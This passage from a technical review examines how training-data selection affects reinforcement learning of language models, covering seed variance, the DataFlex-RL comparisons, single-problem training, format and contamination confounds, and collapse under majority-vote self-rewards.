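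Pang and colleagues then used DPO on the wider-gap pairs, followed by supervised training on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. This worked better than discarding the small-gap pairs, so they contain something useful. But it doesn't show that their labels are right, because imitating the worse answer does little harm when the two are about equally good.

### Model capacity

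Gao and colleagues' explanation is that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of a dataset, adding the easiest pairs first, and estimated which share gave the best performance. The estimates were 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. A 7B model also did slightly worse with a 3B model's difficulty ranking than with its own.

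This fits the capacity explanation, but label errors could produce the same pattern. If a larger model is better at recognising mislabelled pairs, it will place more of them at the very end of its ranking. A later cut-off would then be enough to remove them.

Small models don't always need easy examples, since Pikus and colleagues' 4B model gained most from the hardest tenth of GSM8K. These were still grade-school problems, and about a third of the updates had groups with both correct and incorrect answers, so the model could evidently solve many of the problems at least some of the time.

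Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, compare model sizes under GRPO more directly. They identified 46 attention heads, small components of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose removal hurt its predictions on olympiad problems more than on simple arithmetic. They ranked about 17,000 problems by how strongly these heads responded, adjusted for problem length, and trained on different tenths of the ranking. They repeated the procedure with a 1.5B model. The table shows by how many points training on the lowest-scoring tenth beat training on the highest-scoring tenth.

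| Benchmark | 7B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| MATH-500 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | −1.8 | +0.4 |

Whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples worked better depended on the benchmark and, on three of the four benchmarks, on model size. For the 7B model, training on the lowest-scoring tenth scored 2.0 points above random selection on GSM8K but 1.6 points below it on AIME.

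Chen and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring problems are unfamiliar but solvable for the 7B model, while the 1.5B model fails them too often to get mixed groups. However, the evidence for a reversal is weak, because the 1.5B results come from three seeds and the highest-scoring tenth did unusually well in one of them. Without that seed, the lowest-scoring tenth leads by 0.6 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on OlympiadBench, as it does for the 7B model.

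The score also explains less than 2% of the variation in pass rates, so the experiment provides little evidence about difficulty in the usual sense. Each model had its own ranking, so the lowest-scoring tenth contained different problems for each. Chen and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on the problems that scored highest for the 7B model, and the results were close to those from random selection. To test the role of capacity, they would have needed to train the 1.5B model on the problems that scored lowest for the 7B model and see whether the problems that helped the larger model were too hard for the smaller one.

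### Prompts the model already solves

Pikus and colleagues use the variance argument to explain their result, since hard prompts keep producing mixed groups for longer than easy ones. Across their models and subsets, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in gains.

They tested this explanation with Llama 3.1 8B, which started with much lower accuracy on GSM8K. If easy prompts teach little because the model already solves them, they should help a weaker model more, and they did. The easiest tenth produced mixed groups in 21% of updates, and its gain was only 3.8 points below that of the hardest tenth. This is the best support for any of the four explanations, though it comes from one model and one task.

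The model could probably solve most of the easy prompts from the start, rather than learning to solve them through repetition. The runs used one prompt per update for 1,000 updates, and a tenth of GSM8K is about 750 problems, so the model saw each problem only once or twice. Any pass-rate filter would therefore have rejected the easiest tenth.

DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, however obvious the preference is, and Gao and colleagues made a single pass through the data. The model can therefore still learn from an easy pair under DPO, whereas GRPO gets no signal from a prompt the model always solves, even the first time.

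### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test the four explanations together, researchers would need tasks with an exact but graded reward, such as programs scored by the share of tests they pass. They could then vary prompt difficulty and the reward gap independently, using four training sets of equal size, one for each combination of hard or easy prompts and wide or narrow gaps. For GRPO, the gap would be the spread of rewards among the model's own rollouts.

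The difficulty ranking should not depend on the models in the experiment. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues rank examples by applying item response theory to the outputs of thousands of language models. This method, from educational testing, estimates a question's difficulty from many test-takers' answers. A similar ranking would let a small and a large model train on the same easy and hard sets.

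Researchers would run DPO and GRPO on each set with several seeds. They would repeat the DPO runs with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, so that most labeling errors fall on narrow-gap pairs. They would also repeat the GRPO runs, replacing any group whose rewards are all identical until every set had supplied the same number of groups with differing rewards.

| Explanation | Result it predicts |
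|---|---|
| "Hard" has two meanings | Wide gaps help with both hard and easy prompts, while hard prompts help GRPO at either gap |
| Label errors | Wide gaps help DPO with the noisy labels but not with the exact ones |
| Capacity | The same hard prompts help the large model but not the small one |
| Easy prompts are already solved | Hard prompts lose their advantage under GRPO when every set supplies equally many mixed groups |

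More than one of these predictions could be correct. The comparison of model sizes would probably be the most informative, because Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used each model to rank its own data in their main comparisons.

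## Whether selection beats uniform sampling at the same budget

Some researchers doubt that the choice of examples makes a real difference to the trained model, which the dispute over easy and hard examples takes for granted. Liang and colleagues point out that selection methods are often introduced together with a new base model, prompt template, verifier or rollout budget, any of which could produce the reported gain. The gain could also come from a lucky random seed or from benchmarks that happen to suit the method.

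### How much scores vary by chance

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the spread between runs was about twice the usually quoted error bar. It concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for it to measure.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) works out how many seeds a claim needs. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the gain, its figures correspond to roughly

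n ≈ 16 · (σ/Δ)².

With σ at 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 seeds, a gain of 3 points requires 44, and a gain of 2 points requires about 99. Most of the gains in the previous sections are smaller than 5 points, and few of them were measured with more than three or four seeds.

However, σ varies widely. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, it was 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model and about 0.5 or less for a 32B model. At σ = 1, four seeds are enough to detect a gain of 2 points. A developer has to measure σ before deciding how many seeds to run.

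Small benchmarks also add noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC. They recommend averaging at least 10 runs, whereas the published AIME score for LIMR, the learning-curve method, averages four. When they retested several 1.5B models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, the gains on AIME 2024 fell within the spread of the starting model's own scores.

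### Thirteen configurations under one recipe

Liang and colleagues built DataFlex-RL to rule out these alternative explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with five rollouts per prompt, on 15,000 prompts split equally among mathematics, logic and science. Only the data policy changed between configurations. They ran each of the 13 configurations with the same 12 seeds and tested every run on 12 benchmarks, averaging scores within each domain and then across all three.

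Uniform sampling raised the overall score from 42.01 to 49.77, a gain of 7.76 points (95% interval 7.28 to 8.25), so the model had plenty to learn. The table compares each selection or reweighting method with uniform sampling, seed by seed.

| Method | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep groups with a pass rate between 20% and 80% | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Keep the half of each group with the most reward variance (PODS) | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
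| Keep the three rollouts with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Keep the half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Give improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| Weight by a power of the advantage | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| Weight by the exponential of the advantage | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| Double the weight of rollouts with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |

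Every interval includes zero, and seven of the eight estimates are negative. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a method has no effect, but for seven of the eight methods, the upper end is hard to reconcile with a gain of even 1 point. The experiment was precise enough to detect a gain of that size. The interval around the uniform score implies a σ of about 0.76, so by the formula above, 12 seeds can detect a gain of roughly 0.9 points. The average across domains also didn't hide a large gain in mathematics, where the best method beat uniform sampling by only 0.2 points.

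Across all 12 seeds, selecting for the largest advantages did worse than uniform sampling, although it beat the other selectors in the first three.

The other four configurations changed the mixture of domains. Three adaptive mixtures beat a fixed equal mixture by 0.16 to 0.61 points, again with intervals that include zero. Even these small gains are doubtful, because the fixed mixture scored 49.00 and uniform sampling scored 49.77, although the two train in the same way as the paper describes them. That 0.77-point difference is larger than any of the three gains, and all three adaptive mixtures scored below the original uniform runs.

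On Llama 3.1 8B, uniform sampling gained 10.25 points. The three selectors with paired comparisons scored 0.3 to 1.1 points below it, but the intervals for these differences include zero. On other sizes of Qwen2.5, the pass-rate filter scored 0.8 points below uniform sampling at 1.5B and 3B, and 1.2 points above it at 14B. The filter might do better on larger models, but each of these Qwen2.5 results is based on three seeds.

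### Matched controls and the choice of benchmarks

A selector changes both which rollouts the model trains on and how many. In a smaller experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the 7B model, Liang and colleagues separated these effects with two controls. The matched-random control keeps as many groups or rollouts as the selector does, but picks them at random. If it scores as well as the selector, the selection signal added nothing. The matched-token control keeps the selector but continues training until the updates have used as many tokens as uniform sampling did. If the score then rises, training on less data had limited the selector's score. The table gives overall scores, with standard deviations across three seeds.

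| Selector | Chosen by the signal | Same number at random | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate from 20% to 80% | 53.8 ± 1.4 | 54.3 ± 1.9 | 54.3 ± 4.1 |
| Most reward variance | 53.4 ± 0.6 | 50.9 ± 3.2 | 54.6 ± 1.7 |
| Largest advantages | 52.9 ± 0.7 | 52.3 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.1 |

PODS beat random selection by 2.5 points, so its signal seems to help, but the random runs varied too much for three seeds to confirm this. Random selection did slightly better than the pass-rate filter. The controls are more useful as examples of how to test a selector than as evidence about these three selectors.

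Liang and colleagues also ranked nine configurations of this model under two summaries of the same runs. The first was the balanced average over all 12 benchmarks, and the second covered the five mathematics benchmarks and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, leaving out logic. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.33, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The reward-per-token selector and the pass-rate filter ranked highest under the first summary, while the largest-advantage selector and the middling-reward weighting ranked highest under the second. Rankings from two other ways of averaging all 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from the balanced average.

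The correlation of −0.33 shows that a team that tests only on mathematics, as most work in this field does, may choose a different best method from a team that tests more widely. It doesn't show that methods good at mathematics are bad at logic, because with nine configurations, unrelated rankings could easily produce a correlation of this size by chance.

### What the test leaves out

Advocates of selection can reasonably reply that all eight methods in the first table act after the model has generated its rollouts, so none of them can save generation compute. The methods also don't replace what they discard. Dropping groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail barely changes the update, but the pass-rate filter also drops useful groups. It keeps only groups with pass rates strictly between 20% and 80%, so with five rollouts it rejects every group with one or four accepted rollouts. For a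 prompt that the model solves half the time, that is a third of the groups containing both passes and failures. DAPO, by contrast, replaces the groups it drops. When the rollout budget is fixed and discarded groups aren't replaced, a tie with uniform sampling is about the best one should expect.

Predicting which prompts will be useful before generating rollouts can do better, and the predictors described earlier used far fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) found that with eight rollouts per prompt, uniform sampling left most of each batch without a learning signal. Prediction recovered most of the lost signal, but became less reliable as the policy changed. A third option is to decide during generation. VIGOR, the method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), extends the rollout budget step by step, and only for prompts whose rollouts so far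 differ in reward. It matched ordinary GRPO with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts in mathematics and 1.49 times fewer in coding. DataFlex-RL did not test methods of this kind, since its adaptive mixtures act before generation but choose among three domains rather than individual prompts.

A method can also be worth using if it reaches the same final accuracy sooner. TrajVal did so in two-thirds as many steps as uniform sampling, not counting its probe. Comparing final scores would miss this advantage if uniform sampling had already levelled off by step 300. If scores were still rising then, a faster method should have had a higher score, but no method was clearly ahead.

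The benefit of selection also depends on the prompt pool. Chen and colleagues found that their selection beat random choice by up to 2.9% on a varied pool of about 17,000 problems, but had no detectable effect on a pool of olympiad problems. DataFlex-RL's 15,000 prompts cover three domains but come from established datasets, which leaves few low-quality prompts for a selector to remove. The Goldilocks selector, which beat tuned GRPO by about 4 points, chose prompts before generation from a pool of more than 3 million. The DataFlex-RL and Goldilocks results can both be right, because filtering finished rollouts from a clean pool gains little, while choosing prompts in advance from a large, uneven pool can gain a few points.

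Liang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the recipes they tested. They say it doesn't establish that the methods are equivalent to uniform sampling, and doesn't rule out gains with longer training or in other settings.

### Training on a single problem

If the choice of examples matters, it should matter most when there is only one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. To find the problem, the team had first trained on the whole set and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied from epoch to epoch, so selection required an additional training run.

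The ranking mattered little. The team tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 of them raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The problem ranked last of the 1,209 raised it by 36 points, a larger gain than the team got from six of the eight problems they tried from the top 17. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong reference answer and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward.

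Qwen2.5-Math-7B did somewhat better when trained on the 16 highest-ranked problems than on 16 random ones, averaging 42.5% versus 40.2% over six benchmarks. AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, accounted for 1.4 points of the 2.3-point difference. For each run, the team reported the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the one-problem experiment with randomly chosen problems as controls. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 40.8% to 65.2% with the selected problem, and to 58.7% and 63.0% with two random ones. On AMC, one of the random problems did slightly better than the selected one. Llama 3.1 8B started at 32.5% and ended between 30.3% and 33.1% whichever problem it trained on, while the full dataset raised it to 38.6%. On a set of logic puzzles, the full dataset raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6%, and no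 single-problem run exceeded 2.4%. Qwen never solved the selected logic problem, so it gave no training signal. When trained on puzzles it sometimes solved, Qwen improved on puzzles of the same type but not on others. Training on a single problem seems to bring out what a model can nearly do already, which would explain why so many different problems work.

The newest comparison is *ReSI-Math* (2026), in which Cui, Yang and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on one problem at a time. They selected problems with a score that multiplies p(1 − p) by how much the model's answers disagree and by the share of answers that the verifier can parse. Over four benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 53.23%, compared with 53.31% after training on a random problem and 54.16% after training on the selected one.

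An advantage of 0.85 points from one run of each is weak evidence, and the control makes it harder to interpret. The random problem came from the same pool of 28, which a search had already narrowed down from 243, so the control could be unusually strong. But the untrained model had failed 18 of the 28 problems in all 16 attempts, so a random draw had a 64% chance of picking a problem the model could learn almost nothing from at first. The chosen problem had a pass rate of 6 in 16. The result may therefore show only that it is better to train on a problem the model sometimes solves than on one it never solves, and any pass-rate filter would have removed the problems it never solves.

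Wu and colleagues, who designed SHIFT for budgets of this size, say that RLVR is highly sensitive to which examples are chosen when there are few. The results from the 14 single problems partly support this, since even the 12 good ones differed by 10 points. The experiments have not shown that any score reliably finds the best examples.

### Answer format and contamination

Much of the gain from training on a single problem comes from better answer formatting, not better problem solving. Math benchmarks usually require the final answer to be in a box, a piece of typesetting code that the grading program looks for. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B boxed only 60% of its MATH-500 answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it for any answer that the program could parse, right or wrong, its score rose to about 65%. Rewarding correct answers to the best-studied single problem added another 7.4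 points. Training on the weakest of the 12 useful problems brought the score to 64%, no better than the format reward.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured the same effect on released models. Lyu scored stored outputs twice, once with answer-reading programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepts both boxed and unboxed answers. In one case, reinforcement learning appeared to raise accuracy on school science questions by 30.6 points under the first method and 9.8 under the second. Across four 7B models trained on mathematics, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics came from a change in answer format. For a 32B model trained with another recipe, the share was about 2%, because its base model already boxed its answers when asked.

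Gains from learning the answer format can be mistaken for a benefit of selection when a paper compares a model trained on a selected subset with the untrained model, or reports that 1% of the data recovers most of the gain. Any subset that teaches the model to put its answer in a box can produce these results. The risk is smaller when a paper compares two trained models after long runs, since both have probably learned the format by then. Grading errors can also go unnoticed. Liang and colleagues had to discard an earlier set of Llama scores because their evaluation program had silently marked some mathematics tasks as zero.

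Contamination means that benchmark problems were in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%, respectively. On a benchmark released later, Qwen completed none of the problems. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

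If a model has memorised the test, almost any training that prompts it to recall the answers will raise its score. Training on one problem can then appear to work as well as training on a thousand, and a developer may credit the selection rule. Liang and colleagues checked their training prompts against the benchmarks and found no match, but this doesn't rule out memorisation, because the overlap is in the pretraining data. *Mirage or Method?* argues that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Its single-problem runs also raised Qwen's score from 27% to between 60% and 69% on a set of invented arithmetic operations that showed no sign of contamination. Either way, a test on which the model is already strong is a poor measure of the value of particular examples.

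### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

| Hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Starting model, prompt template, verifier and training settings, with the settings tuned for uniform sampling too | Another part of the recipe produces the gain |
| Total compute, including rollouts spent on scoring and on discarded prompts | The selector gets a larger budget |
| Amount of data, using a random subset of the same size | Training on less data produces the gain |
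| Training seeds, with enough of them for the size of the gain | Chance decides the ranking |
| The rule for choosing a checkpoint, using separate validation problems | The best of many noisy scores looks like progress |
| Benchmarks and answer-reading program, including a benchmark newer than the model | Format, memory or a missing domain decides the winner |

A comparison between datasets of different sizes can't fix both the number of training steps and the number of passes over the data. A smaller dataset gives each example more updates if the steps are fixed, and gives the model fewer steps if the passes are fixed. *Learning from Less* (2026) fixed the steps, and accuracy on a counting task fell once the mixed-difficulty training set grew beyond 100 examples, although validation rewards were still rising when training stopped. A selector that kept 100 of 500 examples might therefore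 appear to choose well only because the smaller set suited the step limit. The limit on answer length can also distort the comparison. On large graph problems, the model often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so a selector could improve results by avoiding long problems. Varying the budget and plotting accuracy against total compute would reveal both effects.

Cui and colleagues compared training on three problems, chosen one after another, with training on the whole pool, and gave each method exactly 33,600 rollouts. Training on the chosen problems scored 2.9 points higher on a 2B model and 0.9 higher on the 8B model, but 0.6 lower on a 4B model. As often happens in such comparisons, the count leaves out the search that created the pool. That search began with 16 rollouts on each of 243 problems. These first 3,888 rollouts equal about 12% of the training budget.

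## Whether agreement and confidence track correctness

When a developer has reference answers, a poor selection signal mostly wastes training. Without reference answers, agreement or confidence also determines which answers earn reward, so training reinforces a confident mistake as it would a correct answer. These rewards do produce early gains, but the gains don't show that agreement and confidence keep tracking correctness as training continues.

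### Sharpening toward the majority answer

Suppose a share p of the policy's rollouts on a problem give the majority answer, and training rewards that answer as TTRL does. He and colleagues show from the exact solution of the RLHF objective that the majority answer's new share is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right. With p = 0.4 and β = 1, a wrong majority answer's share of the rollouts rises to 0.64 after one step, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three, while the share of a correct answer that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum at every step, but a real gradient update moves only part of the way.

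He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes some progress. In the idealized case, the combined share of the other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step, or 0.37 when β is 1. They call this sharpening, since the model ends up always giving the answer it initially gave most often. They also trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers' shares rose from between 7% and 15% of the rollouts to over 98% after 50 steps.

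The result assumes that the reference policy moves along with the policy and that each problem's majority answer stays the same. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, the optimum in the example would remain at 0.64 however long training lasted, but many RLVR runs have no KL penalty to keep the policy near that model. The majority answer can change when a model trains on many problems at once. In the TTRL experiments, a small model's single answers became over 20 points more accurate than its starting majority vote, which couldn't have happened if every problem had kept its first majority answer.

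Most confidence rewards have a similar effect because they are higher for answers that are already more probable under the model. Self-certainty is a partial exception, since a very improbable answer can also score highly on it.

### Early gains and later collapse

In a longer run, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with reference answers and once with majority votes. At first, training with votes matched or beat training with reference answers on three competition benchmarks. Then the vote-trained model's benchmark accuracy fell, as did the share of its rewards that agreed with the reference answers, while the reward it assigned itself kept rising.

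The team varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five reward signals. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Larger votes made the collapse happen sooner. It happened within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with 8 or fewer remained stable for a full pass. A larger vote more consistently picks the model's most likely answer, right or wrong, so training reinforces that answer more strongly.

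A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. This is a weak test of the penalty, because at that β the formula above allows almost all the probability to move to the majority answer in one step. A much stronger penalty might prevent collapse, but it would also limit how much the model could improve.

Sequence probability favours short answers, so rewarding it made the model's answers too brief. Rewards based on token entropy or mean log-probability led to repetitive text, because models can predict repeated tokens with high confidence. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly. Across the different numbers of rollouts, self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much, so it is a partial exception to the paper's claim that every method's performance rises and then falls.

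The time to collapse also depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. He et al. define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, so measuring it requires reference answers, although they say the test needs none.

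### Training on one problem at a time

To test whether the early gains come from correcting mistakes or from strengthening existing preferences, He and colleagues trained the same 1.7B model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs, with mean log-probability as the reward. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. This answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of the 25 problems, with two becoming right and one becoming wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in what it already preferred. The outcome depended mainly on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

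Training on a wrong answer can still help with other problems. In a second experiment, the team trained the model on each of six problems where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. The model had also learned to answer those two problems correctly in the first experiment, so they were favourable test cases.

In a third experiment, the majority answers used as pseudo-labels were wrong for nearly all of the 32 training problems, yet the model's scores on AIME and AMC rose. The content of the labels can't explain this improvement. More likely, the model learned to finish or format its answers, as in the earlier single-problem experiments. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence that the pseudo-labels were right.

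### Why a few problems are safer than many

The number of training problems strongly affected collapse. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 problems or fewer were stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller runs with three seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. They suggest that a model overfits a small set locally, without much change in its behaviour on other problems. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was twice as large for the policy trained on 512 problems as for the one trained on 32.

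The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why their number matters. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters that the problems share. In the model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of answering + on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i affects only that problem, v affects all of them and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for a certain format or number. When the reward is a majority vote among three rollouts, the average push on a problem's log-odds is proportional to

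F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of answering +. The push favours whichever answer is already more likely. With a step size of η, the log-odds of each problem change at the rate

(η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · (the average of F over all problems).

The first term makes the model's more likely answer to each problem even more likely. It shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term shifts the answers to all the problems in the same direction and doesn't shrink with N. If half of the problems lean toward + and half toward −, their effects cancel, but random sampling always leaves a slight imbalance. This imbalance grows while p is between about 21% and 79% and shrinks once p is outside that range.

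With few problems, each one settles on its own answer before the tilt can grow much. With many, they settle so slowly that the tilt has time to pull them all to the same answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F* / F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial tilt, a is the starting log-odds of the preferred answer on each problem and F* = 0.096 is the largest value of F.

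In Ding's simulations, the numerator is about 2.6. If λ = 0.1 and the model starts out 62% sure of its preferred answers, F(a) is 0.058 and the logarithm is 0.51, so N_c is about 510, compared with a simulated threshold of 536. When the starting confidence was 75%, the simulated threshold rose to 8,740, and above 79% no run collapsed, even with ten times as much training. This would explain why a model that is already confident can train safely on more problems, though it would still become even surer of wrong answers it was already confident in.

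Ding then tested the theory on a small Transformer that judged whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version had a readout that cancelled any shift common to all inputs, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias to this version, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in this network.

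The theory was much less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured each network before reinforcement learning and used a simulation to predict whether most runs in a given setting would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of the settings, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictions ranked the runs fairly well by risk, but 43 of the 44 errors were missed collapses. In one setting, the theory predicted essentially no growth in the tilt, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

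Ding also tested a proposed remedy, a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. This stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another balanced rule unrelated to the task. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the theory is only a plausible explanation of the threshold between 128 and 512 problems, and developers can't yet use it to calculate a safe number of problems.

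### Correct answers that lose the vote

Sometimes a wrong answer takes the lead in the vote only after training has begun. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while three models trained on their own majority votes. Across two benchmarks, they classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. Another 44.5% were problems the models could already solve.

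Lin and colleagues examined the MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. By the last third, it almost never won. They call the period before this loss the correct-answer extinction window. Once the model stops producing the correct answer, a reward based on its own rollouts can't bring that answer back.

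The paper argues that stable average accuracy hides much of this damage, but its figures are hard to reconcile. It classes 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems as degraded for the Llama model, with accuracy on them falling by an average of 63 points, and reports gains only on the 0.2% that were newly learned. Average accuracy should then have fallen by more than 30 points, but the main results show it rising from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints or sampling settings. It is credible that the model lost correct answers, but how many is uncertain.

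Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as an early warning that needs no labels. The flip rate typically rose while answers were competing, then fell before accuracy visibly dropped. But it also falls when the model settles on a correct answer, so a falling flip rate alone can't be used to tell whether the majority answer is correct.

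Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer is unstable and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It often skips updates on a once-contested problem if one answer later becomes dominant. Replacing ordinary TTRL with TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues say that the method works best when the model initially solves about 30% to 70% of the problems, and that its settings may need tuning for each dataset.

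### Removing the wrong pseudo-labels

If wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026) tested this on three Qwen3 models by comparing training with reference answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes after masking every problem whose vote was wrong. Performance with ordinary votes improved and then fell sharply, but it remained stable with the wrong votes masked. Pseudo-label accuracy began falling before performance did, which fits a feedback loop in which wrong rewards produce more wrong votes. Results were similar with a Phi-4-mini model and on a set of logic puzzles.

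This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between wrong votes and collapse, because it removed the suspected cause. But masking also changes which problems the model trains on and how many there are. The model is probably often undecided on problems with wrong votes, and in Ding's theory undecided problems drive collapse. A run that masked the same number of problems at random would help separate the effect of wrong labels from that of fewer problems. Masking isn't a practical remedy, because finding every wrong vote requires a reference answer for every problem.

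### Choosing which labels to buy

A developer who can afford some reference answers should spend the budget where they would change training most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures this with the corrective advantage gap,

gap = ‖A − Ã‖,

where A contains the GRPO advantages of a problem's rollouts under the reference answer and Ã contains their advantages under the pseudo-label. The gap is the length of the difference between these two lists of numbers.

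In the earlier example, 8 rollouts split 5–2–1 among three answers. If the majority answer is right, the gap is zero and obtaining the label changes nothing. If the answer with 2 votes is right, the gap is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the three is right, the gap is only 2.8, because the label would stop training from reinforcing the wrong answer, but there would be no correct rollout to reinforce instead. Labels are therefore most valuable for problems where the majority is wrong but a fair number of rollouts are right. Entropy doesn't help find these problems, because it is the same whichever of the three answers is correct.

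Computing the gap requires the reference answer, so a method called CARE predicts the gap with two small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the distribution of its votes.

1. The first classifier estimates whether each pseudo-label is right. CARE keeps the most reliable 10% to 25% in the mathematics experiments and reduces their influence on training according to the remaining doubt.
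2. For the other problems, the second classifier predicts how many minority rollouts are correct, which gives an expected gap.
3. CARE buys labels for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the total, and drops the rest.
4. The newly bought labels serve as further training data for both classifiers.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. The "true gap" column uses the actual gap, which a developer wouldn't know before buying the labels.

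| Model | No labels (TTRL) | 20%, random | 20%, highest entropy | 20%, largest true gap | 20%, CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Labeling a random fifth of the problems worked no better than labeling none, and using entropy to choose which problems to label helped little or not at all. In both cases, the model still trained on pseudo-labels for the other 80% of problems, including incorrect ones. CARE even beat selection by the true gap, which also kept the remaining pseudo-labels.

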